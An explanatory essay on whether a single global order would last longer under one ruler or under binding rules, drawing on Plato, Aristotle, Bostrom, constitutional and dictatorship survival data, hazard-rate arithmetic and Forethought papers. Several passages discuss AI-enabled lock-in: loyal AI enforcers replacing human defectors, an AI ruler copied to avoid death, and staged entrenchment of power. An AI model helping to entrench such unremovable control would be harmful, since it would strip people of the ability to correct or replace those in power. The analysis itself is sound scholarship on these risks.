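# How Long a Single Global Order Could Last Under a Ruler or Under Rules

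## What a singleton is and the two forms it can take

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with a single member, to discuss the long-term future of humanity. He gave such an order two powers: it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

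No singleton exists today. Even a world government would not be one if there were independent space colonies within its reach. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He added that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies could stop internal challenges. Such an order could rest on a ruler nobody can remove or on rules nobody can escape, and it is not obvious which would last longer.

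A singleton could end even though, by definition, it can prevent every threat to its supremacy. Having that power now does not guarantee having it a thousand years later. A singleton can also stay supreme while the purposes it serves change completely.

### From dictators to moral codes

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing could threaten it or thwart its plans. Two other examples have no central ruler. In one, all advanced cultures come to share basic values, and those values, together with the people who hold them, count as the "decision-making agency". In the other, a single moral code spreads across the world. It requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, holdouts may do better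 by joining, and the code can become universal. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour worldwide.

The dictator and the code can both solve global coordination problems, such as halting an arms race that no party can safely quit on its own. Another of Bostrom's papers, *The Future of Human Evolution*, has a similar list of "singleton constitutions" and adds a stable alliance of leading powers. It also states that a stable order must have no outside competitors and must run its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise.

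These examples divide according to where final authority lies. In an agent-based order, it lies in the judgement of one ruler or one AI. In a rule-based order, it lies in a text or protocol that binds everyone, including those who enforce it. Both kinds can have laws and leaders, since a dictator may issue thousands of laws and a constitution may create a powerful president. They differ in whether the person in charge or the text prevails when the two conflict. By that test, the dictatorship and the superintelligent machine are agent-based and the moral code is rule-based. A democratic world republic is rule-based for as long as its constitution restrains the elected government. One variety of rule-based order is the verified protocol, in which software or inspection carries out the rules and anyone can check, or even prove, compliance without having to trust the parties.

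The test sometimes gives an unexpected answer. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Such a project might become powerful enough to govern the world, and it would have to choose a constitution for its AI to follow. The note argues that the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board ultimate authority wherever the constitution is unclear, and over any change to it. Final authority would then rest with the judgement of a few people, even though the world had a written constitution and machines that obeyed it.

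### Plato and Aristotle on laws and the best man

Greek philosophers argued over a smaller version of this choice. In Plato's *Statesman*, the chief speaker, an unnamed visitor, holds that a wise and kingly man should have power over the laws. He argues that people and their actions differ and human life keeps changing, so no simple rule can be right for everyone at all times. Law tries to be such a rule, and he compares it to "a stubborn and ignorant man" who allows no questions even when someone has thought of something better. He gives the example of a physician who goes abroad and leaves written instructions for his patients. If the physician comes home early and finds that a change in the winds calls for a different treatment, it would be ridiculous for him to feel bound by those instructions.

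The visitor then retreats a long way from this position. He says that human cities do not produce rulers who are superior from birth in body and mind, as beehives do. The tyrants who arise in cities also set the laws aside in the name of what is best, but they act out of desire and ignorance. So Plato has him recommend a second-best course, written laws that nobody may break. Such laws would hold back knowledge, and the visitor describes how medicine and navigation would decay under rules that an assembly had voted on. But an ignorant official who broke the rules for gain or as a favour would do still more harm. Subjects would have trouble telling him from the wise ruler, since both break the law and can give the same excuse.

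In *Politics*, Book III, Aristotle asks whether it is best to have a good man or good laws in charge. He reports the case for the man in nearly Plato's terms and adds an example from Egypt, where a physician could depart from the treatment prescribed by law after the fourth day, but did so earlier at his own peril. The case he gives for law is that it lacks the passions natural to the human soul. In the next chapter, in Michael Pakaluk's translation, he gives the view that anyone who wants a man to govern "slips a beast in as well", because spirit corrupts even the best rulers, while law is "intelligence but without desire". On this view, if individuals must govern, they should do so as guardians of the law, which appoints them to settle what it leaves open and allows them to amend it.

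Both philosophers were asking which arrangement governs better, but their arguments also bear on which would last longer. If a text cannot be written to anticipate every particular case, it will fit more cases badly as the centuries pass, and people will have more reason to stretch it, evade it or discard it. A ruler with passions may change goals from one year to the next.

### Interpreters, enforcers and the ways an order can fail

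Thomas Hobbes objected to Aristotle in *Leviathan* (1651) that no man believes the law can hurt him when it is only "words and paper, without hands and swords of men". Every rule-based order needs an enforcer with the force to make decisions hold, and an interpreter to decide what the rules require in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes a long disagreement about interpreters. Some theorists think a court's final decision exemplifies the rule of law, while others think that rule by a court, especially a politically divided one, is as much the rule of men as rule by any junta or committee.

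An agent-based order also has an interpreter and an enforcer. A dictator can decide alone what the regime's aims require, but needs help to arrest everyone who resists. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines an extreme case in which the ruler, interpreter and enforcer are all the same mind. Stalin, in the 1950s, uploads his mind to a computer or trains an AI to imitate it closely, then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

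An order with these parts can fail in several ways. Capture happens when someone gains control of the ruler, the interpreter or the enforcers and uses the order for ends it was not meant to serve. Value drift is a change over time in an agent's aims that its earlier self, or its makers, would reject. Reinterpretation changes the accepted meaning of a rule without changing its wording. A loophole is conduct that satisfies a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Enforcement drift happens when monitoring or punishment weakens while the rules formally stay in force.

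Value drift and the last three can all occur under either a ruler or rules. A rule-based order has interpreters whose values can drift, and a ruler's orders to a distant subordinate have loopholes, as any statute does.

### Four things that can last

How long an order lasts depends on which part of it has to survive. That could be the person or individual AI at the top, the regime (the organisation that holds power and passes it on), the text of its rules, or the practice, meaning what the order does to the people who live under it.

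One part of a political order can last while another changes. A ruler who never died might reign for ten thousand years and end up wanting the opposite of what he wanted at the start, so that his practices changed even though he remained in power. A ruling party can outlive its founder. Judges can come to read a constitution in a way that would have appalled its drafters, even if its wording never changes. A new constitution can also copy the old arrangements so closely that nobody's life changes.

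The choice among the four can determine the result of the comparison. A ruler's lifespan and a constitution's measure different things, and a pure case of either form has a ruler or a constitution but not both. Both forms have practice, so it is the fairest basis for comparing them. MacAskill similarly considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any individual or regime. He includes values that contain a way to revise themselves. Some such allowance is necessary, because a constitution that changes through its own amendment procedure has not failed, and neither has a ruler who changes course in a way their earlier self would have accepted. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, likewise describes institutions that are stable against some things and not others. For example, an institution's values might change only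 through the decisions of certain people.

### Hazard rates and half-lives

The hazard rate of an order is the chance that it ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. In general, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out, the chance of surviving to time t depends on all the hazard that has accumulated up to t. If the hazard has the same value h every year, the formula is simple:

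S(t) = exp(−ht)

This is the only survival curve without memory, meaning that an order that has stood for a thousand years is exactly as likely to fall next year as one that began yesterday. Like a radioactive atom, an order with a constant hazard h has a half-life, the time by which its chance of survival has dropped to one half. This is about 0.693/h. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that under a constant hazard the half-life is also the median time remaining from any moment.

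Even odds of lasting a million years therefore require a hazard of 0.693 divided by 1,000,000, or about 7 in 10 million a year.

| Chance of ending each year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 1 in 22,000 | effectively none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 37% | effectively none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 90% | effectively none |
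| 7 in 10 million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 99.999% | 99% |

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that humanity's risk of extinction from natural causes is probably less than 1 in 870,000 a year. An order with even odds of lasting a million years would need a total yearly risk, from human and natural dangers together, of about 7 in 10 million, or 1 in 1.4 million. That is lower than the tightest bound they could place on the natural dangers alone.

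Independent risks add up, and the largest dominates the sum. A dictatorship with a 1-in-50 chance each year of falling apart over the succession and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a coup would have a half-life of 33 years. If medicine ends ageing and thereby removes the succession risk, the half-life rises to about 690 years and stays there until the risk of a coup falls.

The hazard may not stay constant. If Plato was right about law, it rises when a fixed text governs a changing world. A singleton might also drive its hazard down. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a dominant group could first invest in enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend the order's expected lifespan to a few hundred years, and so on. For example, if the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls each year by 1% of its current value, the total over all future years is 1, which leaves the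 order a 37% chance of never ending.

Uncertainty about a constant hazard can also make it appear to fall over time. Ord notes that when a group mixes things with different constant hazards, the group's survival curve declines more slowly than an exponential. If a new order is equally likely to have a yearly hazard of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, it has less than a 1% chance of reaching its 500th year under the higher hazard. An order that does reach it therefore almost certainly has the lower hazard. Observers would rightly expect it to last much longer than they expected at its founding, although it has not become any safer.

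### Lock-in, and whether lasting is good

Long survival is related to lock-in but is not the same thing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is a lock-in event by their definition, though no institution survives it.

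They preferred this to the definition in Ord's book *The Precipice*, under which key aspects of a civilisation's future are locked in when they are almost impossible to change. It is unclear who must be unable to change them. If an all-powerful ruler could change everything but is certain not to want to, the future is as settled as it would be under a text that nobody can alter, yet a definition based on ability would not count it as locked in. MacAskill regards people in power who could change course but won't as one of the central examples of lock-in.

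Either form might last extremely long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could store and copy an entire regime, and that a global government's constitution could endure for an extremely long time with AI's help and no competition from other states. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go furthest, arguing that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say this is a claim about feasibility, not about what people will choose to build.

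Bostrom held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a bad one lacks the outside correction that a bad state receives. A state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may invade it, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and flourishing societies elsewhere may give its reformers a model. A singleton has no neighbours to correct it in these ways. Their absence also removes several of the things that bring regimes down, so good and bad singletons alike should last longer.

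Bostrom thought that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see a plausible case for institutions that are stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They concede that building such institutions might require some of the same procedures that would lock in much more specific values.

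## How long rulers, constitutions and treaties have lasted

No single global order has ever existed, so the evidence about how long rulers and rules last comes from ordinary states, which have neighbours, rivals and leaders who die. Political scientists have recorded when hundreds of constitutions and dictatorships ended, and most ended within a generation.

### Constitutions since 1789

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tried to record every constitution that an independent state had adopted since 1789. They count a constitution as ended when another replaces it or a government formally suspends it, but not when it is amended through its own procedure, however extensive the changes. Of the 792 constitutions they found, 192 were still in force in 2006. They estimated that half of all constitutions end within 18 years and that 19% last at least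 50. About 7% end in less than two years.

Other writers usually quote a slightly higher median lifespan of 19 years, from *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. That median is the better one to use because it rests on a larger census, though the difference hardly matters. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, his estimate of how long it takes for a majority of living adults to die.

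Very old constitutions are rare. Eighteen independent states wrote 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814. Only the American and Norwegian ones survive, as Ginsburg and Melton (2014) point out in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*. By 2014 only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had lasted 100 years, although any written after 1914 could not yet have done so.

Whether the risk rises or falls with age matters a great deal for a singleton. Plato's view of law implies that old constitutions are in more danger than young ones, and some do become outdated. Germany's constitution of 1871, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. Elkins and his co-authors also saw why the risk might fall with age. A constitution can become so much a part of a country's politics and culture that people stop thinking of replacing it.

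The 2007 paper found two peaks of risk, at around 10 and 35 years, while the book found only one. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, Elkins quoted the book's estimate that the yearly risk climbs to about 2.7% at age 15 and then declines to about 2% by age 50. Those levels look too low. Even if constitutions faced the peak risk every year, half would last more than 25 years, but the median lifespan is 19. The survival figures in the 2007 paper imply a yearly risk of just under 4% up to age 18 and about 3% from then until 50. The estimates differ in level, but both show the risk falling somewhat with age.

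This is weak evidence that any particular constitution becomes safer as it gets older, because some constitutions are more fragile than others and the fragile ones tend to fail first. In the 2007 data, constitutions lasted a mean of 10.2 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. Fifty-year-old constitutions may be safer than young ones mainly because so many of them belong to countries where constitutions last.

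### What makes a constitution last

Elkins and colleagues consider a president or prime minister who wants more power than the constitution allows. The leader first decides whether to overstep its limits. A leader who does so can either work within the constitution, by amending it or getting a court to interpret it favourably, or discard it. The choice depends on how hard it is to change the rules legally and on whether other people would resist.

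Brazilian presidents have escaped term limits both by replacing the constitution and by amending it. The constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Under the constitution of 1988, a later president who wanted a second term got an amendment through the legislature, and the constitution stayed in force. Mexico is a rare case where the limit has held. Its constitution of 1917 allows a president one term, and no president has managed to break the rule.

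Citizens can stop an overreaching leader if they act together, but anyone who resists alone will fail and suffer for it, so each has reason to keep quiet unless the others are likely to act. A written constitution can help them coordinate by defining in advance what counts as a violation. It works best if people know what it contains and regard it as theirs, which is why the three political scientists expected constitutions to last longer when the public helped make them.

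They tested this against the whole census, allowing for wars, coups, wealth and ethnic divisions. Public ratification, by referendum or by an elected convention, was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum confers little legitimacy.

Ease of amendment had a much larger effect. A constitution whose amendment procedure was one standard deviation easier than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one whose procedure was one standard deviation harder. If the risk of ending was constant over those 50 years, it was about 0.7% a year for the first and 4% for the second. Constitutions that gave courts the power of review had about a 43% lower risk of ending, which the political scientists attributed to judges' ability to adapt an old text to new conditions.

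The amendment result follows partly from the definition of death. If legal change never kills a constitution, making legal change easier will prevent some deaths. Norway's constitution shows how much can change while a constitution still counts as surviving. It turned 200 in 2014, after 316 amendments in 67 different years, and Ginsburg and Melton credit this flexibility, more than anything else, for its survival. The original text kept Jews and Jesuits out of the kingdom and gave the vote only to property holders and civil servants. Amendments removed all of these provisions and turned a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary democracy. Because these changes followed the constitution's own rules, it has not failed, even though it did not preserve the practices it prescribed in 1814.

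The third design feature is detail. In 2007 the political scientists expected long, specific constitutions to fail sooner, because leaders would come into conflict with more of their rules. They found that lengthier constitutions lasted slightly longer. By the time of the book, they had made specificity part of their theory. Ginsburg and Melton argue that parties who can agree on details probably trust each other, that detail gives clear guidance in a crisis, and that specific promises give powerful groups a stake in the constitution. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, so it deserves less confidence than the finding on amendment, which they had predicted.

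The US Constitution, the most famous survivor, does not fit the theory. It is hard to amend, short on detail, and not especially inclusive in its origins, and the model built by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) predicts that it would not last long. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of the book, they compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite a diet of chocolate and port and a smoking habit.

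### Dictators and their regimes

*New Data Set*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, is a similar census of dictatorships, and identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the basic rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence policy, so a regime can outlast its leader. Iran's clerical regime, for example, counts as one regime although it had two Supreme Leaders in that period. The Shah's monarchy, which it overthrew, counts as a separate regime.

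The median regime lasted 14 years, and leaders lasted an average of seven years before being ousted. About 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime.

How long a regime lasts depends a great deal on who holds power. Military regimes, in which officers rule collectively, failed at a rate of about 13% a year, while monarchies failed at about 2%. Military regimes and personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments, both had a median life of eight years. Monarchies and regimes led by a dominant party typically lasted about as long as the median unbroken stretch of dictatorship in another data set, which was 23 years. The figures for monarchies rest on few cases, since only 12 fell during the period and seven were still in power when it ended.

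Personalist dictatorships are the closest in these data to a pure agent-based order, and they are among the shortest-lived regimes. Their leaders and regimes fall at similar rates, usually because they fall together. A dictatorship with a royal family or a ruling party does not depend only on the dictator's judgement, and it has a body that can decide who rules next. The long-lived autocracies may last partly because they have a few rules.

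Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, concluded that a dictator's death in office, unlike most changes of leader, rarely leads to a change of regime. According to a summary from Frantz's university, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2012, and the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases. The figure for all other kinds of exit, such as coups and civil wars, was 43%.

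Comparing a dictator's death in office with a coup or civil war somewhat understates how dangerous the death is for the regime. A dictator who dies in office has, almost by definition, kept enough followers loyal to the end, and they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges. A coup or civil war often happens because the regime is already failing. An ordinary year is a better benchmark. A median life of 14 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 5% a year, but 13% of regimes fell within a year of a dictator's death. The samples differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but a dictator's death still appears to more than double the usual risk.

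Long-serving rulers are more relevant to a singleton than the average dictator. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied leaders from 1992 to 2019, excluding monarchs. They cite the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that the longer a dictator has held power, the less likely insiders are to remove him. Of the personalist leaders who left power after ruling for at least 20 years, 40% died in office, 20% left after protests and 13% left through civil war. Among those who were also at least 65, half died in office.

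Those shares suggest how much an end to ageing would prolong a ruler's time in power. If every risk of losing power stayed constant and death accounted for 40% of exits, abolishing death would lengthen a ruler's expected remaining time in power by two thirds. If death accounted for half, the time would double. Even then, a ruler could expect to stay in power for decades rather than millennia.

Autocracy usually continued after these long reigns. One year after the departure of a leader of any type who had ruled for 20 years or more, the same regime was in place in 45% of cases, a new autocracy in 31% and a democracy in 24%. Democracy followed 20% of the personalist leaders in this group, and only 8% of those who were 65 or older when they left. However, repression tended to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader left, most of all after a long personalist reign. Kendall-Taylor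 and Frantz suggest that this may be a return to normal, since repression tends to increase as such reigns go on.

### Treaties and their members

Unlike most national constitutions, a treaty can end because its members leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no end date, but it let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised that side's supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June, 30 years after it was signed.

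A treaty or organisation with many members can survive the departure of one. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which still binds nearly every other state. The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, lost Germany, Japan and Italy in the 1930s and dissolved itself in 1946, after the United Nations was founded. These cases illustrate how treaties and international organisations end, but they don't show how often this happens.

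Treaties of this kind are also a poor model for a global rule-based order, because a powerful member that could leave on six months' notice would threaten a singleton's supremacy. To become a singleton, a treaty would have to lose its exit clause and gain some means of keeping its members from leaving.

The early United States went through something like this change. Under the Articles of Confederation, the central government could not raise taxes or overcome barriers to trade between the states. The delegates who met to revise the Articles ignored the amendment procedure and wrote a new constitution, so Elkins and colleagues count the US Constitution as a replacement. It has lasted much longer than the Articles did.

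### Why the figures do not rank rulers against rules

A dictator lasts about seven years, a dictatorship 14 and a constitution 19, but for several reasons these figures do not show that rules outlast rulers.

The data on constitutions and dictatorships cover different periods, the first beginning in 1789 and the second in 1946. In the 2007 census, constitutions lasted an average of 21 years up to the First World War and only 12 years after it, which is no better than the record of dictatorships. However, the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones reported in November 2025 that countries in several regions have replaced their constitutions less often since 1945. France had 13 constitutions before then, lasting about 12 years on average, and has had two since, averaging 39.5 years. Jones did not examine Africa or Asia, so both findings may be right.

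The populations also overlap, because the census of constitutions includes those of dictatorships, where the text often could not restrain the ruler. Many of these constitutions were never rule-based orders, if the test is whether the text prevails when it conflicts with the ruler. The dictatorship data exclude democracies, where constitutions have the best claim to final authority.

A country's constitution can also change without its regime changing, and vice versa. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and the 2007 census, more than any other country, yet the three political scientists describe its rule over that time as consistently authoritarian. Chile kept its constitution through a change of regime. General Augusto Pinochet's government produced the constitution in 1980 to give legal form to its dictatorship, and a heavily amended version was still in force when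 Jones wrote, after the dictatorship had ended. Colombia moved between regimes several times under a single constitution. Counting constitutions would make the Dominican Republic look much less stable than Chile, although counting regimes would suggest almost the opposite.

Regimes often change without a new constitution. New constitutions came within three years of only about half of all transitions towards democracy and a third of those towards autocracy.

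How long an order has lasted depends on what has to stay the same. The data on leaders track the person, the data on dictatorships track the regime, and the data on constitutions track the text. None of them measures how long people in each country lived under much the same restrictions and rights, regardless of what happened to the leader or the wording.

Even a clean ranking of these forms would be of limited use, because they differ far less from one another than from a very long-lived singleton. Monarchies failed at 2% a year and military regimes at 13%, a ratio of six or seven. An order with a 50% chance of lasting a million years needs a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 million, almost 30,000 times lower than that of the monarchies. Even the rate for the most easily amended constitutions, 0.7% a year, would have to fall by a factor of about 10,000.

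### Whether the old risks would apply to a singleton

The case for very long-lived orders therefore holds only if the causes that ended earlier ones disappear. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons why governments were unstable in the past and argues that each might not apply in the future. The paper does not present the list as complete.

The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when it lost a world war. Outsiders can also undermine a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were plainly richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals to attack or undermine it, unless it met an alien civilisation.

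Ageing and death also make regimes less stable, but evidence on the size of the effect conflicts. Caplan regarded succession as by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Data on long-serving rulers help reconcile these findings. Most dictators lose power before old age can matter, so curing ageing adds little to the average. For the few who become secure, death is the main remaining danger, and a ruler of the whole world would presumably be among them. An AI ruler would not age, and copies stored in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins.

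New technology has also changed which values prosper. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once a civilisation had invented everything important. It might stop mattering sooner if one group were so dominant that no invention could let its rivals overtake it.

The last source is rebellion from within. Sometimes a regime's own soldiers or officials turn on it or stand aside, and sometimes rebels win even though its supporters resist. The authors argue that AI systems loyal to the regime could replace the human supporters who might defect, and could also make the regime far too strong for anyone else to defeat.

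These arguments do show that past failure rates are a poor guide to how long a singleton would last. Elkins and colleagues found that defeat in war raised a constitution's risk of ending by about half and that each new constitution in a neighbouring country raised it by 12%. Neither could happen to a singleton, but it could still fail from other causes. If it began with a 4% yearly risk of failure and eliminated nine tenths of that risk, its half-life would be about 170 years. To last a million years, it would have to eliminate nearly all risks, including those that had no time to appear in states that lasted 20 years.

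The list of four sources of instability also fits rulers better than rules. Vargas was the lawful president and in good health, and he scrapped the constitution because it stood in his way. In an agent-based order this would hardly count as a failure, since the ruler's judgement is supposed to prevail. In a rule-based order it is one of the most common ways for the order to end. It can happen without neighbours, new technology or a ruler's death, so a world state could eliminate those three sources of instability and still be exposed to it. Whether loyal AI enforcers would prevent it depends on whether they were loyal to the constitution or to the president.

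### Lock-in escape velocity

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives a numerical example of how a singleton could become more stable in stages. The leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those 10 years to secure another 20, those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", a point at which brief control can become permanent.

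Whether it would be permanent depends on how the risk of losing power changes from term to term. Suppose the first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the chance of losing power in the first term is 10%. The table compares a risk that stays at 10% with one that halves each term, to 5%, 2.5% and so on.

| Terms completed | Years in power | Chance of lasting if risk stays at 10% per term | Chance of lasting if risk halves each term |
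|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |
| No limit | No limit | 0% | 81% |

If the risk of falling stays at 10% per term, the order is certain to fall eventually, because its chance of survival is multiplied by 0.9 each term. If the risk instead halves each term, the risks add up to only 20%, and the chance that the order never falls is about 81%. Even with a constant risk, the order would have a one in six chance of lasting more than a million years, because each term is twice as long as the last. Keeping the risk per term from growing while the terms double would be a remarkable achievement.

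Some evidence suggests that rulers can manage the first step. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their own term limits between 1992 and 2009. Twelve went on to rule for at least another decade or died in office. But this sample includes only leaders who succeeded in extending their limits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also cite a study of leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get around the limit, and roughly half of those failed.

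The yearly risk to constitutions has not fallen as fast as even the slower of the two schedules requires. That schedule requires the risk to halve between year 15, in the second term, and year 50, in the third. According to the estimates that Elkins quoted from the book, it fell by only about a quarter between those ages, and some of that fall probably reflects fragile constitutions failing early. However, nobody was using advanced AI to protect these constitutions.

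MacAskill's example also assumes that the leaders will keep wanting the same thing. When he restated the idea in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), a reader, Jacob Watts, objected that it seemed to hold the motives of those in power constant. This is reasonable for the first 10 or 20 years of one person's rule, but much less reasonable for the term that begins in year 10,230.

The assumption is even harder to satisfy for a rule-based order, because officials must spend each term strengthening the constitution instead of their own position under it. MacAskill thinks this can happen, and suggests that the American founders may have managed it by writing liberal values into a constitution that has preserved them, in a modified but recognisable form, for more than two centuries. He also describes a version that starts with a global convention adopting a constitution for a single year and then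 renegotiating it. Each renewal would give the people in office a chance to make the order last longer or to rewrite it in their own favour.

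## Capture of the ruler or of the enforcers

Getúlio Vargas could declare Brazil's constitution void in 1937 because the army went along with it. Rulers and constitutions both need enforcers, who must have some reason to obey. Fear of punishment is part of the reason, but someone has to carry out the punishment, and that person needs a reason to obey too. Political writers have long applied the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guards?", to soldiers.

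David Hume thought that a government's power rests on the population's shared recognition of it. The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, turned this idea into a small game. Two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If one claims the harvest and the other steps back, the claimant gains and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and both lose. But if everyone recognises the same person as ruler, the ruler can settle the matter by naming one of the two. Because each peasant expects the other to follow the ruling, the one named can claim the harvest with confidence and the other does best to step back, even with no enforcer present.

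Soldiers face a similar problem, because the safest choice for each depends on what the others do. A soldier may be shot for refusing an order alone, or tried for obeying it after all the others have refused. When Civil Guards seized the Spanish parliament in February 1981, several regional commanders waited to see which way the rest would go. King Juan Carlos then appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution. He had no new troops to send, but his appearance gave each commander a good idea of what the others would do, and the coup collapsed the next day.

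Dragu and Polborn make the same point about administrators, whom every ruler needs to carry out policies. If all officials know the human rights laws, and know that their colleagues know them too, the laws can shape what each official expects the others to do when told to violate someone's rights. Publicising the laws can therefore improve a government's compliance even if no outside body enforces them.

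### When one group will defend another

A ruler who breaks the rules usually harms some people and not others, and those he spares may see no reason to get involved. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens, which their differing interests make harder to solve.

Suppose groups A and B each have 8, and the ruler tries to take 3 from A. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both groups resist.

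| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 4, B has 8 |
| **A gives in** | A has 5, B has 7 | A has 5, B has 8 |

If this happens only once, B does better by staying out whatever A does, since it keeps 8 instead of 7. A can work this out, so it gives in and keeps 5 instead of fighting alone and keeping 4. The groups end up with 13 between them when they could have had 14, and the ruler keeps what he took.

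The result can change if the game continues. Suppose B expects that joining A now will deter the ruler for good, while staying out will cost B itself 3 in every later round. Let δ be B's discount factor, the value today of one unit received in the next round. Resisting is then worth 7 now and 8 in each later round, and staying out is worth 8 now and 5 in each later round. B should resist if

7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

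which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4. In other words, B should pay 1 today to avoid losing 3 a round from the next round onwards, unless it cares less than a quarter as much about the next round as about this one.

That condition is easy to meet if the rounds are a year apart. But if B discounts the future at 5% a year, something 28 years away is worth only about a quarter as much as the same thing today, so B would not resist if rulers attempted a seizure only once every 30 years. A ruler can also buy B off. If he gives B all 3 units he took from A, B needs a discount factor of at least 4/7 to refuse them and fight. If B believes it will always be the favoured group, it will never resist, however patient it is.

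Patience isn't enough. B has no reason to help A unless it expects A to help in return, which is why it matters that a constitution defines violations in advance.

Weingast applies his argument to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, and the Tories let him. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 members of both parties supported his removal. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed royal acts that Parliament would no longer tolerate, such as suspending laws without its consent. If a later king did any of these things, both parties would have the same signal to oppose him.

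On this view, a constitution limits a ruler only while obeying it is in the ruler's own interest. According to Marletta's *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown*, once the people in a political system think that compliance no longer benefits them, the constitution can no longer coordinate them, and abandoning it becomes the rational choice. A constitution that lasted 200 years because everyone expected everyone else to defend it may have little force a week after that expectation ends.

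### Why an autocrat needs a court

Myerson argues that an absolute ruler, who answers to nobody, would have trouble coming to power in the first place. To defeat his rivals, he needs supporters who take risks now in return for rewards later. Once he has won, he no longer needs most of them and would rather keep the money. If nothing will stop him from cheating them, they have no reason to fight for him.

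In Myerson's model, a ruler collects revenue from an island until a challenger defeats him, and each side's chance of winning a battle depends on how many captains it has. One of his examples has revenue of 90 a year, a discount rate of 5%, a challenger every five years on average, and a cost of 5 to each captain who fights. In equilibrium, each side has 30 captains. Each captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the ruler pays out 75 of his 90 and keeps 15.

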